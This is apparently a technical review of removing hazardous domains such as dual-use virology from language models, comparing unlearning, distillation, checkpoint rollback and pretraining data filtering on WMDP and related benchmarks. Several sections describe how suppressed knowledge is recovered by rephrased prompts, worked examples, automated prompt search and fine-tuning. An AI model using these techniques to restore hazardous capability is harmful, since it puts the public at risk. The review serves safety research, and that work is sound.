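# Removing Whole Domains from Language Models: Unlearning Compared with Retraining, Distillation and Pretraining Filtering

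## What are the ways to make a language model lack a whole domain?

Domain removal is the attempt to make a language model lack an entire body of knowledge or skill, called the target domain, while keeping its other abilities. The target domain is usually dual-use, meaning that it has both good and harmful applications. For example, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) points out that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons. Developers also filter what users type and what the model returns, and they train models to refuse dangerous requests. But these defences leave the capability in the model, and an adversary can get at it with a cleverly written prompt or a little further training.

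Suppose a developer tests a finished model on WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that stands in for hazardous knowledge), and the model scores high on dual-use virology. The developer plans to publish the model for anyone to download and alter, so filters around it will not help, because whoever downloads it can leave them off. The developer needs to remove the model's knowledge of dual-use virology while preserving everything else, including general biology and medicine. The options for doing this depend on how the model learned the virology.

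### How a domain gets into a model

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show how much a model can learn from that task alone. One of their examples is a sentence that names Virginia Woolf as the author of "A Room of One's Own". A model that gives her name a high probability has in effect stored a fact about literature, and a model trained on virology papers stores virology in the same way. This knowledge is stored in the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that set how strongly the model's internal units act on one another. No part of the weights is labelled "virology". Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remark that the internal organisation of these models is not well suited to removing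 a capability after training.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, over and over, to lower a quantity known as the cross-entropy loss. For a text of *T* tokens it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the weights and *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, given the tokens before it. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the sum (with natural logarithms). At one in a hundred it adds 4.6. The same number works as a gauge of capability: a low loss on virology papers from outside the training data means that the model predicts virology well, and a successful removal should push that loss up while the loss on other text stays put. It is only a proxy, and Rathi and Radford back it with exam questions and free-form answers for their largest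 models.

Language models are trained in stages. Pretraining uses an enormous mixed corpus, much of it from the web. Mid-training, or annealing, is a late stage of pretraining that uses selected high-quality data. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), this data leans towards specialised material such as code and mathematics but keeps some of the general mix. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller dataset, for instance to make it follow instructions.

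*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI that were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then 100 billion in mid-training. For the larger model, these stages and a short extra one for long documents took about 47 of the 56 days of work. The whole run would cost about $2.75 million at market rates for the processors, which is low by industry standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so proposals to retrain one are rarely welcome.

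Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint. Prompting is not training because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, a prompt changes the context the model works from and leaves the weights unchanged. Removing a domain affects only the weights, so a user can still paste a virology paper into the prompt.

### Removing records and removing a capability

Much of the early research on removal dealt with particular records rather than whole domains. A patient or a novelist may want their records taken out of a model for reasons of privacy or copyright, and a law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may back the request. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests such cases, using the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles as the material to remove, called the forget set. The rest of the training data is the retain set. Removal succeeds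 if the model behaves as though the forget set had never been in its training data. Nobody should be able to detect that the records were once there, so an abnormally high loss on a patient's file is as much a failure as an abnormally low one.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the condition formally. Training involves chance (the random starting weights, for one), so the same data can yield many different models, and the comparison has to be between distributions of models. Let *R* be the training data without the forget set. Unlearning is exact if

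$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

where Θ′ is the model after unlearning, Θ with the subscript *R* is a model trained from scratch on *R*, and the script L denotes the distribution of each. Approximate unlearning lets the two distributions differ by up to a set tolerance, on some chosen measure of distance.

Retraining from scratch on *R* is exact by construction. Other exact methods need less compute, and the best known is SISA. As Lizzo and Heck (2026) describe in *Unlearning in LLMs*, the developer splits the data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so deleting a record requires retraining only the sub-models that used it. SISA needs a special training pipeline from the start and a lot of storage, and it is rarely practical for large language models. Nearly all methods called unlearning in these models are therefore approximate, usually without a proven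 tolerance.

The retrained model is a difficult target even as an ideal, because an unlearning method that ignores the order of a model's training stages cannot match it in every case. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows, by theory and experiment, that methods working only from the forget set give different results depending on that order. When models went through identical stages in different orders, the fall in accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems varied by more than 20 per cent.

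The developer with the virology problem wants to remove a whole domain rather than particular records. The virology may have come in through journal papers, textbooks, news stories and forum posts, and nobody has a list of them. The forget set is therefore only a sample of texts that represent the domain, and these need not have been in the training corpus. The retain set likewise represents what should stay. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and contrasts it with the one from privacy research. The choice of sample matters a good deal. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) warns that a convenient forget set can leave out records that contributed to what the model can do.

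Methods for removing a capability are compared against an oracle model, which is trained from scratch on the same corpus with the target domain perfectly removed. Nobody can build an oracle for a large model, because perfect removal would need perfect labels. It is easy in a small experiment. Lee, Foote and colleagues trained one model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and its oracle on the English alone. An oracle can still score above zero on the target domain. One trained without virology could reason from general biology, and guessing alone gets about a quarter of the answers right on a four-choice test.

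The same model can be a complete success at record removal and a failure at capability removal. For example, a developer might delete a set of virology papers and retrain, only to find that the new model still answers questions about their contents because other papers contained the same facts. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for removing records and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. By their account, WMDP measures only the suppression of a capability. They are right that using the word for both causes confusion, but the wider usage is common. In that usage, unlearning means changing a trained model's weights so that it no longer shows knowledge of the target domain, without retraining it.

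### The routes open to a developer

Unlearning is the obvious first method to try. To remove virology, for example, the developer collects virology texts for the forget set and other texts for the retain set, then briefly trains the model further to make it worse on virology while keeping its performance steady on the rest. Methods differ in what "worse" means. The usual baseline, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), scrambles the model's internal activity on forget-set text. Unlearning is quick and needs few labelled examples. But *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reviews findings that many methods meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it, leaving it hidden in the model.

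Pretraining filtering removes the virology from the corpus before the model is trained. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for knowledge related to biological threats, using a filter that took less than 1 per cent of the computation that training did. It removed whole documents, whereas Rathi and Radford remove single tokens, so that a harmless article with one unwanted passage loses only that passage. Filtering adds a modest amount of work for a developer who has not yet begun pretraining, but the developer in the example has a finished model and would have to pay for pretraining twice.

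A developer can also unlearn first and then distil. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer unlearns virology from the finished model, then uses that model to teach a student that starts from random weights. Because the teacher's outputs no longer show knowledge of virology, the student should not pick up any that remains in the teacher's weights. The text used for distillation needs no labels. Lee, Foote and colleagues, who propose this method, add that companies already distil models to make them cheaper to run, in which case unlearning is a small extra step.

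Sometimes the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint. If the virology was introduced late in training, say with a batch of scientific papers in mid-training, a checkpoint from before that point will not contain it, and the developer can continue training from there without the papers. With Olmo 3's proportions, going back to the end of the main pretraining stage would mean repeating less than 4 per cent of the tokens, plus all the fine-tuning. But a general web corpus is likely to include some virology, so the model may have been learning it from the start of training.

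A developer can train a model with removable parts, but this is not an option for a model that is already trained. Roland and colleagues add small modules to the network, one for each sensitive domain, and steer the updates from virology text towards the virology module. Switching that module off afterwards removes much of the capability. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve some of the network's ordinary units for the same purpose and set them to zero at the end. With modules, one training run produces a version with virology for vetted laboratories and a version without it for everybody else.

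### How to compare them

The first question about any removal is whether it lasts when someone tries to restore the capability by training the model further on text from the target domain. This training is called adversarial fine-tuning, and tamper resistance is the amount of it needed to bring the capability back. Tamper resistance matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their weights. Researchers measure it in different ways. O'Brien and colleagues continue the attack for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, while Roland and colleagues allow about half a million tokens and then measure how much of the capability has returned. A model could therefore do well under the smaller budget and still fail under the larger one.

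Collateral loss is capability outside the target domain that the removal also destroys. It would probably appear first in closely related domains, so Rathi and Radford, whose target is medicine, track biology separately. Raw differences in prediction loss are hard to interpret, so Roland and colleagues convert them into a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.1 on virology means the model predicts virology only as well as an ordinary model did after a tenth of its training. The ideal is 0 on virology and at least 1 on everything else.

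The other two measures are how much computation and labelling each method requires. Computation is easiest to understand as a share of the original training run. Labelling means deciding which texts belong to the target domain. Filtering has to classify every document in the corpus, if only by keyword search, whereas the unlearning step of Lee, Foote and colleagues used labels for less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. More labels also create more chances for error, and Shilov and colleagues note that otherwise harmless documents often contain unwanted content.

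### A few facts and a whole field

Many tests of unlearning use small targets. The news articles in *MUSE* come to 0.8 million tokens, and an earlier benchmark, TOFU, uses 0.15 million tokens about invented people. Virology is a much larger target. A keyword filter for biological threats that O'Brien and colleagues ran over their pretraining corpus of 500 billion tokens removed 8.42 per cent of the documents. Many of those were harmless, because the filter was deliberately broad, but even a small fraction of them would contain far more text than either benchmark's target.

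Removing a field differs from removing a single fact in more than size. A fact has an obvious test question, though its boundaries can still be unclear. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should lack "Paris is the capital of France" may still place the Eiffel Tower in the capital of France. Most of the difficulty with a field is deciding where it ends. Virology shares methods and much of its content with immunology and vaccine research, so any boundary will remove something useful or leave something dangerous. A field also involves skill as well as facts. Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capabilities" for competence that comes from the training data but extends beyond its examples. A model may therefore fail every question drawn from the forget set and still work through a new problem in virology.

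Unlearning also has less of an advantage over retraining when the target is a whole field. Retraining a large model to remove one person's address would be absurd, and a small error in unlearning it would probably do little damage. Removing a field takes a large and varied forget set, and the extra training can disturb far more of what the model should keep. Lee, Huang and colleagues found that existing unlearning methods already struggled as the forget set grew, and their largest sets held only a few million tokens. It is hard to say how far that trend continues without first deciding how to measure a target's size, which could mean its token count, its share of the corpus, or how entangled the domain is with knowledge that should stay.

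## What does unlearning a domain after training do to the model?

Unlearning is a short extra round of training on a forget set and a retain set, and much of the research on hazardous biology uses the same two. The forget set is a collection of biology papers that accompanies WMDP (24,453 documents, by the count of O'Brien and colleagues), and the retain set is WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. According to Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, a typical method looks for the weights θ that minimise

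$$L_{\text{unlearn}}(D_f;\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(D_r;\theta)$$

where the two *D*s are the forget set and the retain set, and λ sets how much the retain set counts. Methods differ mostly in the first term.

### Four objectives

Gradient difference runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. Lee, Foote and colleagues write it as

$$L(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

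where both terms on the right are cross-entropy losses. Lowering the sum raises the loss on virology papers and lowers it on everything else. The difficulty is that cross-entropy has no upper limit. As the probability of the right token approaches zero, the loss on that token approaches infinity, so training can always improve the first term by making the model worse. Lizzo and Heck call gradient ascent, which is the first term alone, notoriously unstable at scale, and the retain term is there to correct it. The developer still has to decide when to stop. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, stop soon after the forget loss passes that of a model trained without the target domain. They regard any further rise as damage to the model.

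Entropy maximisation has a natural stopping point. It trains the model to find every token equally likely on forget-set text:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{uniform}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares the model's next-token probabilities with a uniform distribution, so it reaches zero when the model gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the loss on virology papers would then be about 11.5 per token. An oracle model that had never seen virology would have a much lower loss because it would still know English grammar, so fully minimizing this term makes the model worse at predicting virology papers than the oracle.

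RMU works on the inside of the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, for the next layer to use. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give the objective as

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_F}\left\|h_\theta^{(l)}(x_F) - c\,u\right\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_R}\left\|h_\theta^{(l)}(x_R) - h_{\theta_0}^{(l)}(x_R)\right\|_2^2$$

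Here *h* is the activations at layer *l*, θ₀ is the original weights, and *x* with subscript *F* or *R* is a text from the forget or retain set. The vector *u* is a fixed random unit vector, *c* sets how far to push the activations, and α weights the retain term. The first term pushes the activations for every virology passage towards the same meaningless point, while the second keeps the activations for other text where they were.

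Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The first version of their paper describes a forerunner called CUT, which pushed activations towards those of a model told that it was a novice in the subject. They found that it was enough to compute the loss at one layer and update the weights of that layer and the two before it, which saves memory on large models. Dang and colleagues use a simplified analysis to explain how RMU's push makes the model's next-token scores more random, so that it loses confidence and gives wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU works poorly in the middle and late layers, where the activations can be larger than *c* and the first term fails to converge. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, scales *c* to the size of the activations.

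Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, found that the random target was unnecessary and took a lot of tuning. Circuit breaking, their alternative, only requires the new activations on forget-set text to be at right angles to the old ones:

$$L_s = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h_\theta(x_F)\cdot h_{\theta_0}(x_F)}{\|h_\theta(x_F)\|\,\|h_{\theta_0}(x_F)\|}\right), \qquad L_r = \left\|h_\theta(x_R)-h_{\theta_0}(x_R)\right\|_2$$

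The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The ReLU function turns negative values into zero, so the push ends once the activations reach a right angle. At step *t* of *T*, the total loss is

$$L = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r$$

Training starts with all the weight on breaking the old activations and ends with equal weight on breaking and retaining. Zou and colleagues designed the method to stop harmful outputs in general, and O'Brien and colleagues applied it to biological threats.

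Circuit breaking also leaves the original weights frozen. It trains low-rank adapters, which replace a layer's usual output *W*₀*x* with

$$W_0x + BAx$$

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, and an adapter of rank 16 adds 131,072, or less than 1 per cent. The resulting model is the old one plus a small correction.

### What else the model loses

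Lee, Foote and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model while keeping addition and subtraction. After entropy maximisation, the model still got 80 per cent of addition and subtraction problems right and only 1.3 per cent of multiplication and division problems. RMU did worse on both counts, at 62 and 6.8 per cent. Multiplication is repeated addition, so the model may well use some of the same features for both, which would make this an unusually hard test of precise unlearning.

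On WMDP the damage looks much smaller. Li and colleagues applied CUT to Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and its score on the biology questions fell from 65.5 per cent to 29.3 per cent, where guessing would give 25. Its score on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. A larger model, Yi-34B, dropped from 76.3 to 30.9 on biology and from 72.9 to 69.0 on MMLU. LLMU, an older method based on gradient ascent, did far worse. Zephyr's biology score fell by only six points, but its MMLU score fell by 13 and the model could no longer hold a conversation. RMU is still the baseline for newer methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a new method that, on two small models, gives lower WMDP scores than RMU and slightly higher MMLU scores.

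An average over MMLU's 57 subjects can hide a large loss in one of them. Li and colleagues found that CUT preserved scores in college biology and college computer science but greatly reduced them in virology and computer security. The virology questions are introductory, and a medical student or a network administrator would want the model to have the knowledge it lost.

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how far the damage spreads. They took 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions, found up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles related to each, and had a language model write multiple-choice questions about the articles. They then plotted accuracy against distance from the original topic. All eight unlearning methods they tested on Llama 3 8B lowered accuracy most near the target, and accuracy recovered with distance for nearly all of them. Gradient difference was an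 exception and lowered accuracy steeply at every distance. Earlier evaluations of the same methods had relied on MMLU and reported little general loss.

One cause of collateral loss is that the target domain and the retained knowledge share features inside the model. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations without regard to which features they carry, although different kinds of knowledge overlap there. Wybitul and colleagues tested the effect of sharing directly. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and used the gradient-masking method of Shilov and colleagues to separate biology from the other subjects, applying it for a different share of the training steps in each model. They then unlearned biology from all six and compared them at the point where the loss on biology had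 risen by 0.4, meaning the probability of the right token had fallen by about a third on average. Under RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the models with the best-separated biology lost about a quarter as much performance on the retained subjects as the ordinary model did. The effect was weaker under a third method, which pushes the weights away from their starting values. The masking may have changed other things about the models, but the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six.

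A developer with a finished model has no control over how entangled its knowledge is. Rinberg and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on three other model families and got almost identical curves, so they attribute the pattern of damage to the unlearning method rather than the model. The two findings are compatible if ordinary training entangles biology with related fields about equally in every model.

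The retain set is the other main cause. It protects only the knowledge it covers, and a sample of Wikipedia articles contains little that would help the model separate hazardous virology from introductory virology. In Wybitul and colleagues' experiment, the retain set left out medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology, and performance fell more in these than in the other subjects. Li and colleagues prepared a retain set that included harmless biology, but they got better results with WikiText, because training on text that resembles the forget set tends to teach the model the unlearned material again. They still thought that better methods might make use of the biology set.

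Even a forget set containing only hazardous papers consists mostly of ordinary words. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) attribute the collapse of general ability to methods that penalise every token in the set equally. On their account, lowering the probability of "the" and "because" along with the names of viruses makes the model worse at every kind of text.

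A score close to guessing can be a sign that unlearning removed too much. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) checked a sample of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions by hand and found that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. A model that guessed on the dangerous questions and answered all the harmless ones correctly would score about 37 per cent. The paper's method lowered the score of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 58 to 37 per cent, but the total score doesn't show which questions the model still answers correctly.

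### Suppression or erasure

A model can score badly on WMDP with all its knowledge intact. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activations as it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. The method lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1 to 26.5 per cent, and its MMLU score by less than a point. RMU changes weights in only three of Zephyr's 32 layers. Both RMU and circuit breaking can meet their objectives by garbling the activations on virology text, even if the weights still store the virology.

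The scores also hint at garbling. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, so a model that only lacked knowledge of virology could still use such patterns to score well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Scores of around 30 per cent after unlearning suggest that the model can no longer make sense of the questions, as one would expect if the activations they produce no longer carry much meaning.

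Li and colleagues examined the activations of their unlearned models and found evidence that favours erasure. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from a model's activations. At every layer the probes did only slightly better than guessing, and they concluded that CUT does more than mask the knowledge. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract an answer. It succeeded within 50 steps on the original Yi-34B and failed after 2,500 on the unlearned version, but they tried only one question from each domain. The probe results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a linear probe detects information only if the activations carry it in a simple form, and CUT is designed to disrupt the activations. Knowledge could remain in the weights without showing up in the probe results.

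Changing the prompt alone can recover answers from unlearned models. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested LLMU and RMU and found that rephrasing a question, or putting a few worked examples before it, could raise accuracy on unlearning tests more than tenfold. Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on three models, using prompts that stressed the words the original model had relied on. Averaged over the methods, this restored about half of the forgotten answers about recent news and just under a third of those about the Harry Potter books. For RMU, the figures were lower, at roughly 10 and 14 per cent respectively. Finding the right words required access to the original model, so an ordinary user would probably recover less.

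Fine-tuning on unrelated text gives the clearest evidence that unlearning suppresses knowledge without removing it. Doshi and Stickland found that such fine-tuning could restore almost all of the original performance. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their circuit-broken models on WikiText, the biological knowledge quickly returned. The same training did not improve models pretrained on data filtered to exclude the hazardous material, so the circuit-broken models must have kept the knowledge in their weights rather than learned it from the Wikipedia articles.

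Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tried to measure how much knowledge stays hidden after gradient ascent, RMU and training on incorrect facts. In cases where the unlearned model still did well on other tasks, their attack recovered at least 88 per cent of its pre-unlearning accuracy. Lee, Foote and colleagues found that the capability returns quickly even to a model trained to copy an oracle's outputs. The common methods therefore mostly suppress knowledge of a domain, though they may remove some of it.

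It is less clear how much of the domain unlearning methods suppress. Rinberg and colleagues found that accuracy fell much more on the WMDP questions than on other questions about the same or closely related topics, and they suspect that the methods remove particular phrasings rather than concepts. Part of the gap may come from the questions, since experts wrote the WMDP questions and a language model generated the others from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues, however, tested their unlearned models on 122 biology questions they had withheld from publication as too sensitive. The models did about as badly on these as on the public ones, so the suppression reached beyond the published test, at least to more dangerous material.

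### The case for unlearning

Unlearning is quick. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) trained circuit-breaking adapters in 500 steps of 16 examples each. *HARC* (2026) trained them for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on a single high-end processor. These adapters were meant to block harmful requests in general, but the procedure is the same for a domain.

Unlearning also needs very little data. Zhong and colleagues used 200 questions each to unlearn WMDP's biology and cybersecurity domains, with no hazardous answers or papers in the training set. A developer can prepare this data in an afternoon. They prompted a copy of the model to behave as if it had forgotten the subject, then trained the model to give the same responses without the prompt. The trained model declines to answer, so the method suppresses the knowledge by design.

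Unlearning can match filtering when nobody tampers with the weights. O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with pretraining filtering on models of 6.9 billion parameters. Circuit breaking was slightly better at suppressing knowledge of biological threats on a multiple-choice test, while filtering was slightly better on a harder version that scores each possible answer separately so that the model cannot compare them. Both had similarly minor effects on general ability. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking also kept the model from answering questions about biological threats when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

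Suppression can be enough if users never get hold of the weights. Zou and colleagues applied circuit breaking to Llama 3 8B and tested it with a range of attacks that leave the weights unchanged. The model's average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent, and its score on a test of conversation barely changed. Li and colleagues propose using unlearning in this setting, with a company serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved virologists. If a customer's fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, the company can unlearn it again before the model goes into use, which a developer who publishes the weights cannot do.

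## How does filtering before pretraining work, and what does it fail to remove?

A perfect filter would produce the oracle model, but real filters miss some of the target domain and delete some harmless text. Even a model with no initial knowledge of the domain may infer parts of it from related fields, or use a virology paper that someone pastes into the prompt.

### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues filtered in two stages, a keyword search followed by a classifier. To build the keyword list, they had a language model go through 15,231 papers from the WMDP forget set and extract scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing. They kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences in a mixed collection of biology papers were in papers from the forget set. The final list had 6,178 entries, some as broad as "bioinformatics", and the search flagged any document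 that contained two or more of them.

Flagged documents go to ModernBERT, a small language model suited to classifying text, which the team fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples. Almost all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but dangerous knowledge can also appear in a lecture or an exam, so the team had a language model rewrite papers in those forms and added the results to the training examples. The classifier estimates the probability that each chunk of a document is hazardous, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. The team set the threshold at 0.0105, so a 2 per cent probability for a single chunk was enough to remove a document. At a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents.

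The strong filter deletes every document the keyword search flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of mid-training documents. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses both the keyword search and the classifier in mid-training, where it removed 4.96 per cent of documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on each filtered corpus and another on the unfiltered one. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, so a little of the text in the filtered corpora was used twice.

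For testing, they made two harder versions of WMDP's biology questions. One leaves out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. The other hides the options and checks which answer the model finds most probable. These are the scores before any fine-tuning, in per cent:

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
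| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (general exam) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

With the options hidden, the filtered models do about as well as guessing, which would get 25 per cent. On the multiple-choice version they score roughly ten points above guessing, and some of that is probably test-taking skill. The strongly filtered model still got 49 per cent of the 405 omitted questions right. To test whether the filtered models did badly only because they had seen fewer exam questions, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both scores rose by about two points and the gap remained, so the filtered model does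 seem to lack the knowledge.

The side effects look small. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely changed it. The weak filter also came with a seven-point gain on LAMBADA, which has no obvious connection to biology. That suggests scores can vary a good deal between training runs, so the small loss on MMLU may also be chance variation.

Circuit breaking applied to the unfiltered model did about as well as filtering on these tests. Circuit breaking held up better when the prompt included 16 solved questions, while filtering did better on average against prompts that an automated search had tuned to extract answers. Models that combined the two methods resisted prompts with solved questions better than models with filtering alone.

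Anthropic tried filtering out a wider domain, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They call this a 33 per cent reduction because they count only the margin over guessing, which shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for general knowledge, natural science, prose and code did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model did little better than guessing, so the experiment is a weak test of how much a filter can remove.

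Other large developers also filter their corpora, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed or how they judged the outcome. OpenAI mentions filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge in the documentation for its open-weight model, according to Fortune (2025). Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that the companies withhold pretraining details for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

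### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford filter out single tokens instead of whole documents, aiming to remove medicine while keeping the neighbouring domain of biology. They label every token using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. With the help of other language models, they picked out 600 features that respond to medical text. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are four standard deviations above their usual level. The label then spreads to adjacent tokens on which at least one of the features is active, so that it covers all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

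Running the autoencoder over an entire corpus would take too much computation, so Rathi and Radford used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier combines two small models, one that processes the text forwards and one that processes it backwards, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security depending on the words on either side. On web text it reached an F1 score of 0.894 out of 1. F1 combines the share of medical tokens that the classifier finds with the share of its medical labels that are right.

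There are two ways to use the labels. In loss masking, medical tokens stay in the text but the training loss skips them:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t\in K}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where *K* is the set of tokens that the classifier labelled as non-medical. The model gets no practice at predicting medical words. It still has them as context when it predicts the next harmless word, however, and it may learn something about them that way. Removal also replaces each medical token in the context with a placeholder. This hides the medical words completely but leaves gaps in the sentences.

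Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering on models of 521 million parameters, adjusting each filter to remove between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, the models with token filtering had a lower loss on biology. This is because medical and non-medical text were often mixed in the same document. The document classifier marked 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only about half of their tokens were medical, so deleting them removed about as much non-medical text as medical text. Only about 23 per cent of all documents contained no medical tokens, so most of the documents that the filter kept must have contained some medical text. Models can learn from very little text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents.

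A later comparison is less favourable to token filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered out medicine, training models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. At the largest size, both filters removed 20 per cent of the tokens. Document filtering raised the loss on correct answers by 1.27 for medical questions and 0.44 for biology questions, while token filtering raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. Token filtering therefore removed much more medicine, but the damage to biology grew in about the same proportion. These results don't contradict Rathi and Radford's, because Glarou and Jaggi did not adjust the filters to the same medical loss and tested biology with exam questions rather than research articles. Still, token filtering's advantage in preserving biology may not appear on every test.

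### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford measure the strength of a filter by its compute slowdown. Suppose that a filtered model trained with an amount of computation *C* reaches a loss of *L* on medical text. An unfiltered model would reach the same loss with less computation, and the slowdown *S* is *C* divided by that smaller amount. They estimate the smaller amount from a series of unfiltered models, whose loss falls as a power of the computation:

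$$L_{\text{unfiltered}}(C)=k\,C^{-\alpha}\quad\Rightarrow\quad S=\frac{C}{(k/L)^{1/\alpha}}$$

The slowdown is the inverse of the compute ratio that Roland and colleagues use, so a slowdown of 10 corresponds to a ratio of 0.1.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown on medicine was over 7,000 for token removal and around 30 for document filtering. The model with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. The slowdown can be this large because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If α were 0.1, for example, a slowdown of 7,000 would require a loss only about 2.4 times as high.

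The figure of 7,000 is also less certain than the figure of 30. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew with roughly the square of model size. Their smallest model, with 61 million parameters, would have used about 1/900 as much computation as the largest. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to even less computation than that, so the figure depends on extending the fitted line well below the smallest model.

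The gap between the two filters is narrower on exams. Models with either kind of filtering scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, although those with token filtering did worse on one set. The difference was clearer in written answers to common health questions, which a language model graded. Token filtering made the answers about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's, while document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

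Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Filtered models still improve at medicine with more computation, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. If their loss falls as *mC*<sup>−β</sup>, with β smaller than α, then substituting this into the formula for the slowdown gives

$$S=\left(\frac{m}{k}\right)^{1/\alpha}C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

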